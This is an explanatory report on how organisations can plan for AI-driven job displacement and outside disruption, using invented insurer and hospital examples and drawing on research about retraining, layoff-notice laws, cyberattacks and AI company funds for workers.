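Penhallow, an invented insurer, employs 200 claims handlers and is about to give them AI software. Its managers start by listing what the handlers do. In a 40-hour week, a typical handler spends 12 hours reading documents, six writing letters, ten talking to customers, eight deciding what to pay and four on everything else.

The managers then estimate how much of this AI will do. If it does nine hours of the reading and three of the writing, it saves 12 hours out of 40, or 30%. They shouldn't take that figure from the company selling the software. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) explains that laboratory trials are good at isolating why AI helps, while workplace trials capture how people use it. Penhallow could run its own trial by giving the software to a random half of its handlers for two months, then comparing how many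 claims each half settles and how many complaints it receives.

The result might well be lower than 30%. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) that an AI assistant helped customer-support staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour. New staff gained the most, and the best staff gained very little.

The managers next look at demand. Penhallow expects 20% more claims because it is selling more policies. It would need 240 handlers to process all its claims in the old way, but only 168 if AI takes 30% of the hours. Finally, the managers look at natural departures. If 10% of the handlers leave within the year and nobody replaces them, 180 remain, so 12 people need other work.

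| Assumptions | Handlers needed | Handlers remaining | People who need other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes 30% of hours, claims rise 20%, 10% of staff leave | 168 | 180 | 12 |
| The same, but claims don't rise | 140 | 180 | 40 |
| The same as the first row, but AI takes 40% of hours | 144 | 180 | 36 |
| The same as the first row, but only 5% of staff leave | 168 | 190 | 22 |
| The same as the first row, but checking AI's work uses up 5% of hours | 180 | 180 | 0 |

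Penhallow should first question its assumption that claims will grow. Most of its new customers will have to come from other insurers, which can buy the same software, and they can't all grow at one another's expense. Penhallow should take the no-growth case at least as seriously as the growth case. It may also be expecting too many departures, because people tend to stay in their jobs when few other employers are hiring.

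Managers can then respond in four ways. They can redesign the job, for instance by having handlers phone badly injured customers every week, which they never had time to do before. They can also retrain some handlers to investigate fraud, redeploy others to vacancies that need little training, or dismiss people.

Dismissal is the hardest choice to reverse. If Penhallow dismissed 40 handlers and claims then rose by 20%, it would be 28 handlers short. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. A year later, its chief executive said the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna then began recruiting people for customer service again.

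Waiting is expensive too. If each handler costs $70,000 a year, keeping 40 of them idle for six months costs $1.4 million. A sensible compromise is to fill the vacancies and start the retraining that even the mildest forecast would justify, then repeat the calculation every few months as the software improves.

### What a hiring freeze does to the supply of senior staff

Relying on natural departures avoids layoffs, but Penhallow's figure of 12 assumes that it hires no trainees all year. That would leave it with fewer people to become senior handlers in the 2030s.

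Suppose 60 of the handlers are senior enough to settle disputed claims, and 10% of them, or six, leave each year. Penhallow normally takes on ten trainees a year, and about six of them stay through the five years of training, which is enough to replace the seniors who leave.

If Penhallow stops hiring trainees for three years, it will notice no shortage at first, because earlier trainees will keep qualifying until five years after the freeze begins. Nobody will qualify for the next three years, and the number of senior handlers will fall from 60 to about 44. Hiring more trainees at that point would take another five years to help.

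Penhallow could try to hire experienced people from its rivals, but those rivals may have stopped training people at the same time. The fall in entry-level hiring across the American jobs most exposed to AI suggests that many employers are making the same choice at once.

AI is improving so fast that it may well be able to settle disputed claims by then, in which case Penhallow won't need the 16 seniors. But an insurer that counts on this and is wrong can't recover the five years of training it missed. Hiring ten trainees this year would raise the number of people who need other work from 12 to 22, and hiring five would raise it to 17. It is still worth hiring some trainees in case AI progresses more slowly than expected.

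Those trainees will also need a different way to learn, since AI will handle the simple claims that beginners used to practise on. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 1,174 adults aged 25 to 45 solved a business problem with or without an AI assistant, then did further work without it. AI helped everyone, especially less-educated people. Heavy users did well on the first task however little effort they made, but they did substantially better on the later work only if they had also put sustained effort into the first.

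The experiment gives Penhallow a reason to have trainees decide each claim before they see the AI's answer, though one short experiment can't show how to train someone over five years.

### What losing a job costs

Long-serving workers often earn less for years after a layoff. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that such workers in Pennsylvania in the 1980s lost about 25% of their yearly earnings over the long term. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied people in Washington State who lost their jobs during the Great Recession. Their earnings fell mainly because their hourly pay dropped and was slow to recover. Only 17% of the loss came from leaving an employer that paid unusually well. Even workers who find a new job quickly can therefore lose earnings if it pays less.

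Losing a job seems to do somewhat more harm when technology has disrupted the occupation. Fortune (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs used four decades of data to compare people who lost jobs in such occupations with people who lost jobs in more stable ones. The first group took about a month longer to find a job, and their loss of real earnings was more than 3% larger. Many moved into more routine work, because the technology that eliminated their old jobs had also made their skills less valuable.

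Outcomes vary widely around these averages. *Revisiting the consequences of job displacement* (Hanushek, Janssen and colleagues, 2025) examined West German companies that closed between 2000 and 2005, and found that a minority of workers with catastrophic losses had a large effect on the average. Even workers of the same age, sex and education who lost jobs at the same company could fare very differently. In the long run, workers with catastrophic losses changed industry, occupation and region about as often as the others, but they took longer to do so.

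Moving sooner may not fully explain why the quick movers did better, since some may have had better contacts or received an offer early. But speed, unlike a worker's age or education, is something employers can help with, for example by giving people paid time to look for work before their jobs end.

Knowing whom to help most is harder. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets*, which uses Swedish records, also found that losses varied as much within groups of similar age and schooling as between them. People who were already vulnerable lost the most, and the industry and local job market explained much of the difference between workplaces. An insurer closing an office in a small town should therefore expect to spend more on each worker than one closing an office in London.

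### How much notice the law requires

American notice laws, named after the federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, give some workers two or three months to prepare and others none. Several states have added longer notice periods or questions about AI.

| Rule | When it applies | Notice | What employers must report about AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act | Employers with at least 100 staff that cut at least 50 jobs at one site (in a layoff, normally also a third of its staff) | 60 days | Nothing | In force |
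| New York's WARN Act | Employers with at least 50 staff that cut 25 jobs, if that is a third of a site's staff, or 250 | 90 days | Whether technology contributed, and which technology | In force; question added in March 2025 |
| California's WARN Act | Sites with at least 75 staff that lay off at least 50 within 30 days | 60 days | Which jobs and tasks AI will replace, and what type of AI | Notice in force; AI details due from 2027 |
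| Connecticut's Public Act 26-15 | Employers that file WARN notices | No extra time | Whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technology | In force since October 2026 |
| New York's AI Labor Information Act | Listed companies and those with more than 50 staff | None; a yearly report | Jobs lost, created or left unfilled because of AI | Passed; awaiting the governor's signature in late August 2026 |

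If Penhallow's 180 remaining handlers all worked at one site, Penhallow could dismiss 40 of them without giving notice under the federal, New York or California rules, because 40 is fewer than 50 and less than a third of the staff.

New York's question about AI on layoff notices has produced no useful information so far. More than 160 companies filed notices between the question's introduction and May 2026, and none said that AI or automation contributed, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). AI may not have caused any of those layoffs. But employers may also be unsure whether they have to answer, or whether AI counts if it was only one of several causes, because the state changed the form without changing the law. *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs* (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025) describes the checkbox as mandatory, though.

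Some of the job cuts that employers across the country have blamed on AI were very likely in New York, so some employers have probably given investors and the state different accounts.

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, should be harder to avoid. When AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part", the employer must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of its notice and list the tasks it will automate, according to the text on GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). Workers could use that list to avoid retraining for tasks that machines are about to take over elsewhere. The state will also publish a summary every quarter.

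The act sets no start date, and California laws normally take effect on 1 January. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, gives the start date as July 2027. According to *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*, that is the date for SB 947, a separate law that stops employers from relying only on automated systems to discipline or dismiss someone.

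Unions wanted much more from SB 951. Earlier versions, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), would have required employers to give 90 days' notice, offer displaced workers the first chance at other jobs in the company, and tell the state when they permanently stopped hiring for a job because of AI. Business groups including the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. The final law leaves out all three requirements and calls for a state department to report on hiring by January 2028, including whether employers should disclose such hiring stops.

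This is a serious gap, because young Americans' employment in exposed jobs has fallen mainly through reduced hiring. While the bill was still pending, a legal commentary for Reuters (2026) warned that gradual restructuring and natural departures might not trigger a notice, even if they displaced many workers in total. New York's AI Labor Information Act would cover part of the gap by counting jobs that employers chose not to refill, according to the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026). It would also make public some of the numbers that Walmart's shareholders requested without success.

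Another New York bill would go beyond disclosure and give workers displaced by AI 90 days of continued employment, equivalent pay or retraining. In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would make companies report AI layoffs to the Department of Labor, but it will lapse in January if it hasn't passed.

### Consultation and bargaining

Consultation gives workers a chance to change their employer's plan, whereas notice comes after the employer has decided. European law provides for much more consultation. If Penhallow were in the European Union and wanted to dismiss 40 people at once, it would normally have to consult their representatives first about avoiding some of the dismissals and retraining or redeploying the people affected.

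German workers can also elect a works council, a body that represents staff within a company. The employer must tell the council in good time about plans to use AI, and the council can hire an expert at the company's expense to assess them. It usually can't forbid the change, but when a large reorganisation threatens jobs, it can force the company to negotiate compensation.

Workers often know things that would improve the plan. Penhallow's managers may think that reading documents takes 12 hours a week, while a handler could tell them that three of those hours are spent phoning hospitals for missing pages, which the software can't do. But staff who expect to lose their jobs have a reason to exaggerate such problems, so managers will get better information if they first promise not to dismiss anyone during the trial.

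Jäger, Noy and Schoefer (2022) reviewed research on worker representation in *What Does Codetermination Do?* and found zero or small positive effects on companies and workers. This suggests that consulting workers costs companies little but won't save many jobs by itself.

In the United States, an employer with a union must normally bargain over the effects of layoffs, but only about one worker in ten belongs to a union. Some unions have negotiated terms on AI. Hollywood's writers agreed with studios in 2023 that the studios could not make them use it. The same year, hotel workers in Las Vegas won severance pay of $2,000 for each year of service if new technology eliminated their jobs. Severance terms like this also make the employer count part of the cost of displacement when it decides whether to buy the technology.

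Workers without a union can still ask which of their tasks the company expects to automate, what vacancies it will have and whether it will pay for training. They have more bargaining power before the software works well, while the company still needs their help to test it.

### Does retraining work?

The most encouraging trials tested programmes that train people for a particular industry with help from its employers. Katz, Roth and colleagues (2021) report in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* that such programmes raised participants' earnings by 12% to 34%, mainly by getting them into better-paid occupations and industries.

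Year Up is one of the most successful training programmes. It gives young adults from poor families six months of training in technology or finance, followed by a six-month internship. Researchers randomly assigned 2,544 people at eight American sites to the programme or a comparison group. In the seventh year, people offered a place earned an average of $8,251 (30%) more than the comparison group, according to Social Programs That Work (2026), which reviews evidence from such trials.

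Per Scholas offers a cheaper, 15-week course in information technology. *Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025), from Social Programs That Work, reports on two trials with 1,143 people at one site in the Bronx. Both found that the course raised earnings by about 15%, one over two years and the other over ten. The later trial was part of WorkAdvance, which tested the same general approach with other providers. After seven years, only the Per Scholas site showed a statistically significant gain in earnings, according to CLEAR, the US Labor Department's research review. The quality of the provider seems to matter a good deal.

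Neither programme is a close match for a 50-year-old claims handler. Both screen applicants carefully for motivation or ability, and served people with low incomes who had much to gain from a first good job. They also taught technology and finance skills before ChatGPT existed, and entry-level jobs in those fields are now among the most exposed to AI. An employer should therefore copy how the programmes work with companies that are hiring, but reconsider which occupations to train people for.

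The closest evidence on AI-exposed workers comes from government-funded training in the United States. *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) compared people who took this training with similar people who only got help looking for a job. According to Harvard Gazette (2025), customer service staff, cashiers and office clerks were among the most common exposed workers in the study. For people from highly exposed occupations, training was worth about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 and about $3,000 in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed work.

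An earlier version of the study, with data to 2023, found an average gain of $1,470 a quarter, about 15% of a typical trainee's previous earnings. The gain was 29% smaller, at about $1,040, for people who trained for jobs highly exposed to AI. A claims handler choosing between nursing and data analysis would therefore gain more on average by training in nursing, though many people wouldn't want to be nurses or would be bad at it.

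These figures probably overstate how much the courses helped. People weren't randomly assigned to training, and Hyman and colleagues counted only those who had earnings in all three quarters afterwards, so the average excludes anyone who trained but found no job. The gains also came mostly from years when employers were short of staff, so retraining might work less well if AI eliminated many jobs at once.

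Learning to use AI can still help someone keep a job. In a Danish survey that Hyman and colleagues cite, 43% of workers in occupations exposed to ChatGPT named the need for training as the biggest barrier to using it. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) lists checking an AI's output for accuracy, bias and relevance as one of the practical skills people need. A claims handler could build this skill by keeping a list of the software's mistakes and learning which kinds of claim cause them. The handler would also benefit from processing some claims without the software, because someone who can no longer do the work will struggle to notice when AI does it badly.

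### Who pays for workers who may leave?

Employers often object that they will pay for training and then lose the people they trained. Suppose Penhallow spends $8,000 teaching a handler to investigate fraud, which makes the handler worth $6,000 a year more to the company. Penhallow recovers the cost in 16 months. But if a rival offers the handler $5,000 a year more and Penhallow matches the offer, its gain falls to $1,000 a year and recovering the cost takes eight years. Penhallow might reasonably decide not to offer the course, even though it would benefit the handler and the insurance industry as a whole.

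Katz and colleagues think that fear of poaching probably leads employers to provide too little training of this kind. They also think that transferable, certified skills are one reason the successful programmes work. Employers therefore often have little reason to pay for the skills that are valuable to their workers facing dismissal.

Some companies make workers repay the cost of training if they leave early. This protects the employer but can trap people in bad jobs. New York will restrict many of these agreements from 19 December 2026, according to WilmerHale's *New York Employment Law Developments to Watch* (2026), so employers there will have to rely more on other ways of sharing the cost.

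Several employers can fund training together. Year Up costs about $28,290 a person, and employers cover 59% of it by paying for interns. At the end of the year, they can choose whom to hire from people they have already seen at work, which is worth something even if half of them go elsewhere. The insurers in one city could do the same for fraud investigators, and a trainee who left Penhallow would probably join another insurer that had helped to pay.

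A training levy makes employers contribute, so a company can't save money by leaving training to its rivals. Since 2017, large British employers have had to pay 0.5% of their wage bill above £3 million towards apprenticeships. In England, the number of people starting apprenticeships fell by about a quarter in the levy's first full year, and many employers spent the money on advanced courses for existing staff. A levy meant to protect entry-level jobs should therefore reserve some of its money for new recruits.

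Public training programmes suit people whose employer has no other work for them, since a different company or industry will benefit from their new skills. Taxpayers have some reason to contribute, because people who earn more pay more tax and claim fewer benefits. Year Up returned an estimated $2.46 to society for every dollar spent, according to Social Programs That Work. Penhallow should still pay to train people on its own software and for jobs it needs to fill, because it gets most of the benefit. It should give everyone else time to start a public course while they are still on its payroll.

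## How can an organisation plan for disruption that starts outside it?

Penhallow could test its AI software before deciding what to do about its staff. An organisation has no such control over a criminal who uses an AI agent to break into its computers, or over a supplier that withdraws a model. Nobody can reliably forecast these events, but managers can decide beforehand how to respond.

### Attacks by AI agents

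Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November 2026 that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining hacking software written for security testers with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These agents work fast, search exhaustively and cost little to run. But they were exploiting old weaknesses, and the NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen. An access key that a company left exposed online might once have gone unnoticed by attackers for years, but an agent can find it in minutes.

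Japanese companies reported 2,094 cases of unauthorised access to personal data from 1 April to 16 October, compared with 1,256 in the whole of the previous fiscal year, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). They filed 303 reports in September, or about ten a day, according to Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026). In the first 16 days of October they filed 830, or about 52 a day. These totals exclude financial and telecoms companies.

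Nippon.com links many of the breaches to AI tools but gives no figure for these. The fivefold jump may also overstate the growth in separate attacks, since one break-in at a cloud provider can lead many of its customers to file reports.

Customers can do little to prevent a breach at a supplier. Tuoi Tre News' *Data breaches via outsourced services surge in Japan* (2026) cites a private survey that found a surge in breaches through services such as email distribution. In 2024 criminals attacked the systems of Synnovis, a company that ran blood tests for several London hospitals, and the hospitals had to postpone more than 10,000 outpatient appointments.

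### When a supplier's model disappears

A supplier can cut off a customer for commercial reasons. In June 2025, amid reports that OpenAI would buy the coding-tool maker Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to its Claude models. Windsurf said it had less than five days' notice.

Governments can also interrupt access. Italy's privacy regulator kept ChatGPT offline in the country for about a month in 2023. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara's staff had no email until Microsoft restored it days later. When American officials asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, customers who had planned around the new model had to wait for approval.

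Export controls could affect foreign customers in a similar way. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule restricting exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, which would have limited where developers could run them. The Trump administration dropped the rule before companies had to comply.

A second supplier gives some protection, unless both suppliers resell the same model. An open-weight model on the organisation's own computers is safer still, because its maker can't switch it off remotely. However, a hospital can't simply replace an approved scan reader with a general-purpose model, and any replacement takes time to test.

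### Fraud, lost customers and public anger

In early 2024 an employee at the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, sent criminals about $25 million after a video call in which they used AI to impersonate senior colleagues. A rule that staff must confirm large payments by phoning a known number might have prevented this, but Arup's policy on its own use of AI could not have.

Organisations can also lose customers when other employers cut jobs. If a town's insurance offices close, its restaurants and dentists will lose business whether or not they use AI.

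Public anger is harder to predict. Liu (2026), in *Anthropic commits 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*, reports that 71% of American adults in an August Pew Research Center survey expected AI to mean fewer jobs over the next two years. Some of them may boycott a company that uses AI even if it has not laid anyone off. But people can expect fewer jobs without being angry, so the survey is weak evidence of how many would join a boycott.

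### A plan for a regional hospital

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for several futures without having to predict which one will happen. The oil company Shell made it famous in the early 1970s, when its planners had managers think through a sudden rise in the oil price shortly before one happened.

A planning team chooses a few futures that would require different responses and checks how well the organisation would cope with each. The team then names an early sign of each future, decides what to do when that sign appears, and gives someone the authority to do it.

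Fernbank, the invented hospital group that uses AI to read scans, might have three hospitals in one American region and an annual income of $1 billion. Its plan could look like this.

| Future | Early sign | Agreed response | Who orders it | What reaches the board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use a known software flaw | A software maker warns that criminals are exploiting it | Install the fix within 24 hours or disconnect the system | Security manager on duty | Any missed deadline, within a day |
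| The AI scan reader disappears | The supplier announces its withdrawal, or it fails for four hours | Read urgent scans first and send some others to outside radiologists | Chief medical officer | The backlog, every week |
| Local employers cut many jobs | Layoff notices cover 2% of the region's workers in three months | Pause new building and help patients find insurance | Chief executive | A revised budget |
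| Patients turn against AI | 5% refuse to let AI read their scans in one month | Offer a human-only reading and explain how the hospital uses AI | Chief medical officer | Refusals and complaints, every quarter |

The board should approve the plan and its spending limits in advance, so that it doesn't have to meet at night to decide whether to disconnect the patient website. After an incident, directors can compare when the warning sign appeared with when somebody acted, which helps them meet their duty of oversight.

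Installing fixes within twenty-four hours may be too slow for the most exposed systems. On 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to put less of their technology on the internet and install fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute. But hurried updates can do damage. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and some hospitals cancelled operations. Fernbank should try each fix on a few machines first, even if it has only an hour.

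The hospital also needs to know how long it can manage without its scan reader. Suppose its radiologists read 600 scans a day with AI but only 450 without it. A backlog would grow by 150 scans a day and reach 2,100 in two weeks. A standby contract for 100 scans a day at $60 each would cost $6,000 a day to use and would cut the two-week backlog to 700.

An early sign is useful only if it leaves enough time to act. If Fernbank needs three months to test a new scan reader and its supplier gives 30 days' notice before withdrawing the current one, Fernbank will have no scan reader for about two months, so it should test a second product now.

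Official confirmation of a threat can also arrive late. In June the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States and three other countries warned that AI would transform hacking within months. On 3 November British officials pointed to a surge in newly discovered software flaws, but experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks that used them (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) dated the rise in AI-assisted attacks to September. A hospital that waited for that report before preparing would have started at least two months late.

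Acting on every early warning would be expensive, so Fernbank could scale its response to the strength of each one. The June warning justified listing every system connected to the internet, but not closing the patient website.

The third future could hurt Fernbank's finances badly. Suppose half its income comes from privately insured patients. If a tenth of that business moves to Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and Medicaid pays half as much, Fernbank loses $25 million a year. A $20 million surplus would become a $5 million deficit, even though the hospital would be treating as many people as before.

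### Do scenarios and rehearsals improve decisions?

There is little good evidence that scenario planning makes whole organisations more successful, though experiments on individuals are more encouraging. In *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013), Meissner and Wulf found that management students who used the method made better decisions on a test problem and were less influenced by how the problem was worded. These results from a student exercise may not apply to a hospital in a crisis.

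Scenarios can also make people worse at judging probabilities. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking experts to imagine different political futures in detail. Each future came to seem more likely to them, and their probabilities added up to well over 100%. Fernbank's managers should therefore use their four futures to prepare responses, and estimate the odds separately if they need them for a budget.

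Deciding in advance how to respond has better support. Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006) combined 94 tests of plans of the form "if this happens, I will do that" and found that such plans made people considerably more likely to achieve their goals. Many of the tests concerned personal goals, such as exercise, that don't require anyone else's cooperation.

A hospital's response depends on many people, so they need to practise it together. Before the WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017, Britain's health service had a plan for such an attack but had not tested it locally. The National Audit Office later found that it was not immediately clear who should lead the response. Hospitals and clinics cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. The attack relied on a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier, so installing updates promptly would have helped more than rehearsing the response.

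Hsu and colleagues (2004) reviewed 21 studies of training hospital staff for disasters and concluded that drills helped staff learn procedures and exposed problems in the plans. Most of the studies were weak, and nobody can tell from a drill how many patients it will save. Discussing the exercise afterwards seems to help: Tannenbaum and Cerasoli (2013) combined 46 samples and found that such discussions improved performance by about 25% on average.

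Fernbank could switch off its scan reader for two hours on a quiet day, with extra radiologists on hand. This would test whether the radiologists could keep up and whether staff knew the phone number for the outside radiologists.

### What one organisation can't do alone

Fernbank's standby contract works only if few other hospitals need outside radiologists at the same time. If a widely used scan-reading tool becomes unavailable nationwide, there won't be enough of them for every hospital. A hospital also can't replace the wages and insurance that families lose when local offices close.

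In the United States, unemployment insurance replaces some of those wages. States run it under federal rules and fund it mostly through taxes on employers. Most states pay for up to 26 weeks, but Florida sometimes pays for only 12, and it pays at most $275 a week. Someone who had earned $1,200 a week there would get less than a quarter of that. Graduates who have never had a job generally get nothing, although AI seems to have affected young people looking for their first jobs most.

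Trade Adjustment Assistance, a federal programme, offered retraining and longer support to Americans who lost jobs because of foreign trade. It also paid some older workers who took a lower-paid job part of the difference between their old and new wages. Hyman, Kovak and Leive (2024) found that people eligible for this wage insurance returned to work sooner and earned more over the next four years. The programme did not cover jobs lost to AI alone, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers in 2022. A similar programme for people displaced by AI would be worth trying, though it would help less if there were few jobs to return to.

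The European Union has a fund that can help after large layoffs from any cause, including automation. National governments apply for the money, normally when at least 200 people have lost their jobs, so a small employer's staff may not qualify.

AI companies and foundations have announced money of their own.

| Source of money | Amount announced | Who controls it | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 5% of Anthropic's shares, if stockholders approve | Anthropic | Undecided, but could include help for workers |
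| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion commitment | The Foundation's board | Several programmes, including medical research and reducing AI's risks |
| RAISE US | $500 million or $1 billion | A nonprofit led by Gina Raimondo, a former US commerce secretary | Retraining American workers |
| Rockefeller coalition | More than $800 million of a $1 billion target | The Rockefeller Foundation and its partners | Getting 500,000 Americans into good jobs |

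*RAISE US* (Constantin, 2026) gives both figures for that nonprofit, whose backers include OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Microsoft. The Rockefeller figures, from *Rockefeller Coalition Seeks $1 Billion to Help Americans Find Jobs* (EconoTimes), work out at $2,000 a person. Year Up's training costs about $28,000 a person, so the coalition will have to rely on cheaper help or on money from other sources.

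Anthropic's fund could be by far the largest. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports a $1.5 trillion valuation, which makes 5% of the company worth $75 billion. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the board may contribute another 2% of the shares each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. This design is sensible because the fund would grow most if AI made Anthropic very rich, which is also when many workers might need help.

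Anthropic will own the fund through a limited-liability company, which doesn't have to spend a minimum amount each year. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5% of their assets annually. At that rate, the fund would spend $3.75 billion a year, or $3,750 each for a million displaced workers. American unemployment insurance pays out roughly ten times that total in an ordinary year, and paid more than $500 billion in 2020.

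Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) report in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* that the structure lets Anthropic give money directly to individuals, which an ordinary charity would find harder, and requires less public disclosure. They quote Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, who saw the announcement as "more of an intention to do things in the future". Anthropic had separately committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's economic effects.

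The OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in grants to 163 American nonprofits, an average of about $307,000 each. The nonprofits work in community services, the arts and local journalism, and can spend the money as they choose. Some may help people who have lost their jobs, but the grants don't replace anyone's wages. OpenAI, the company, has also proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would invest in AI-driven growth and pay the returns directly to the public, but it hasn't explained in detail how the fund would work.

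A laid-off worker can look up what unemployment insurance pays and apply for it, but Anthropic has not yet decided who its fund will help. Fernbank therefore shouldn't count on money from the fund when it estimates how many patients will still be able to pay.
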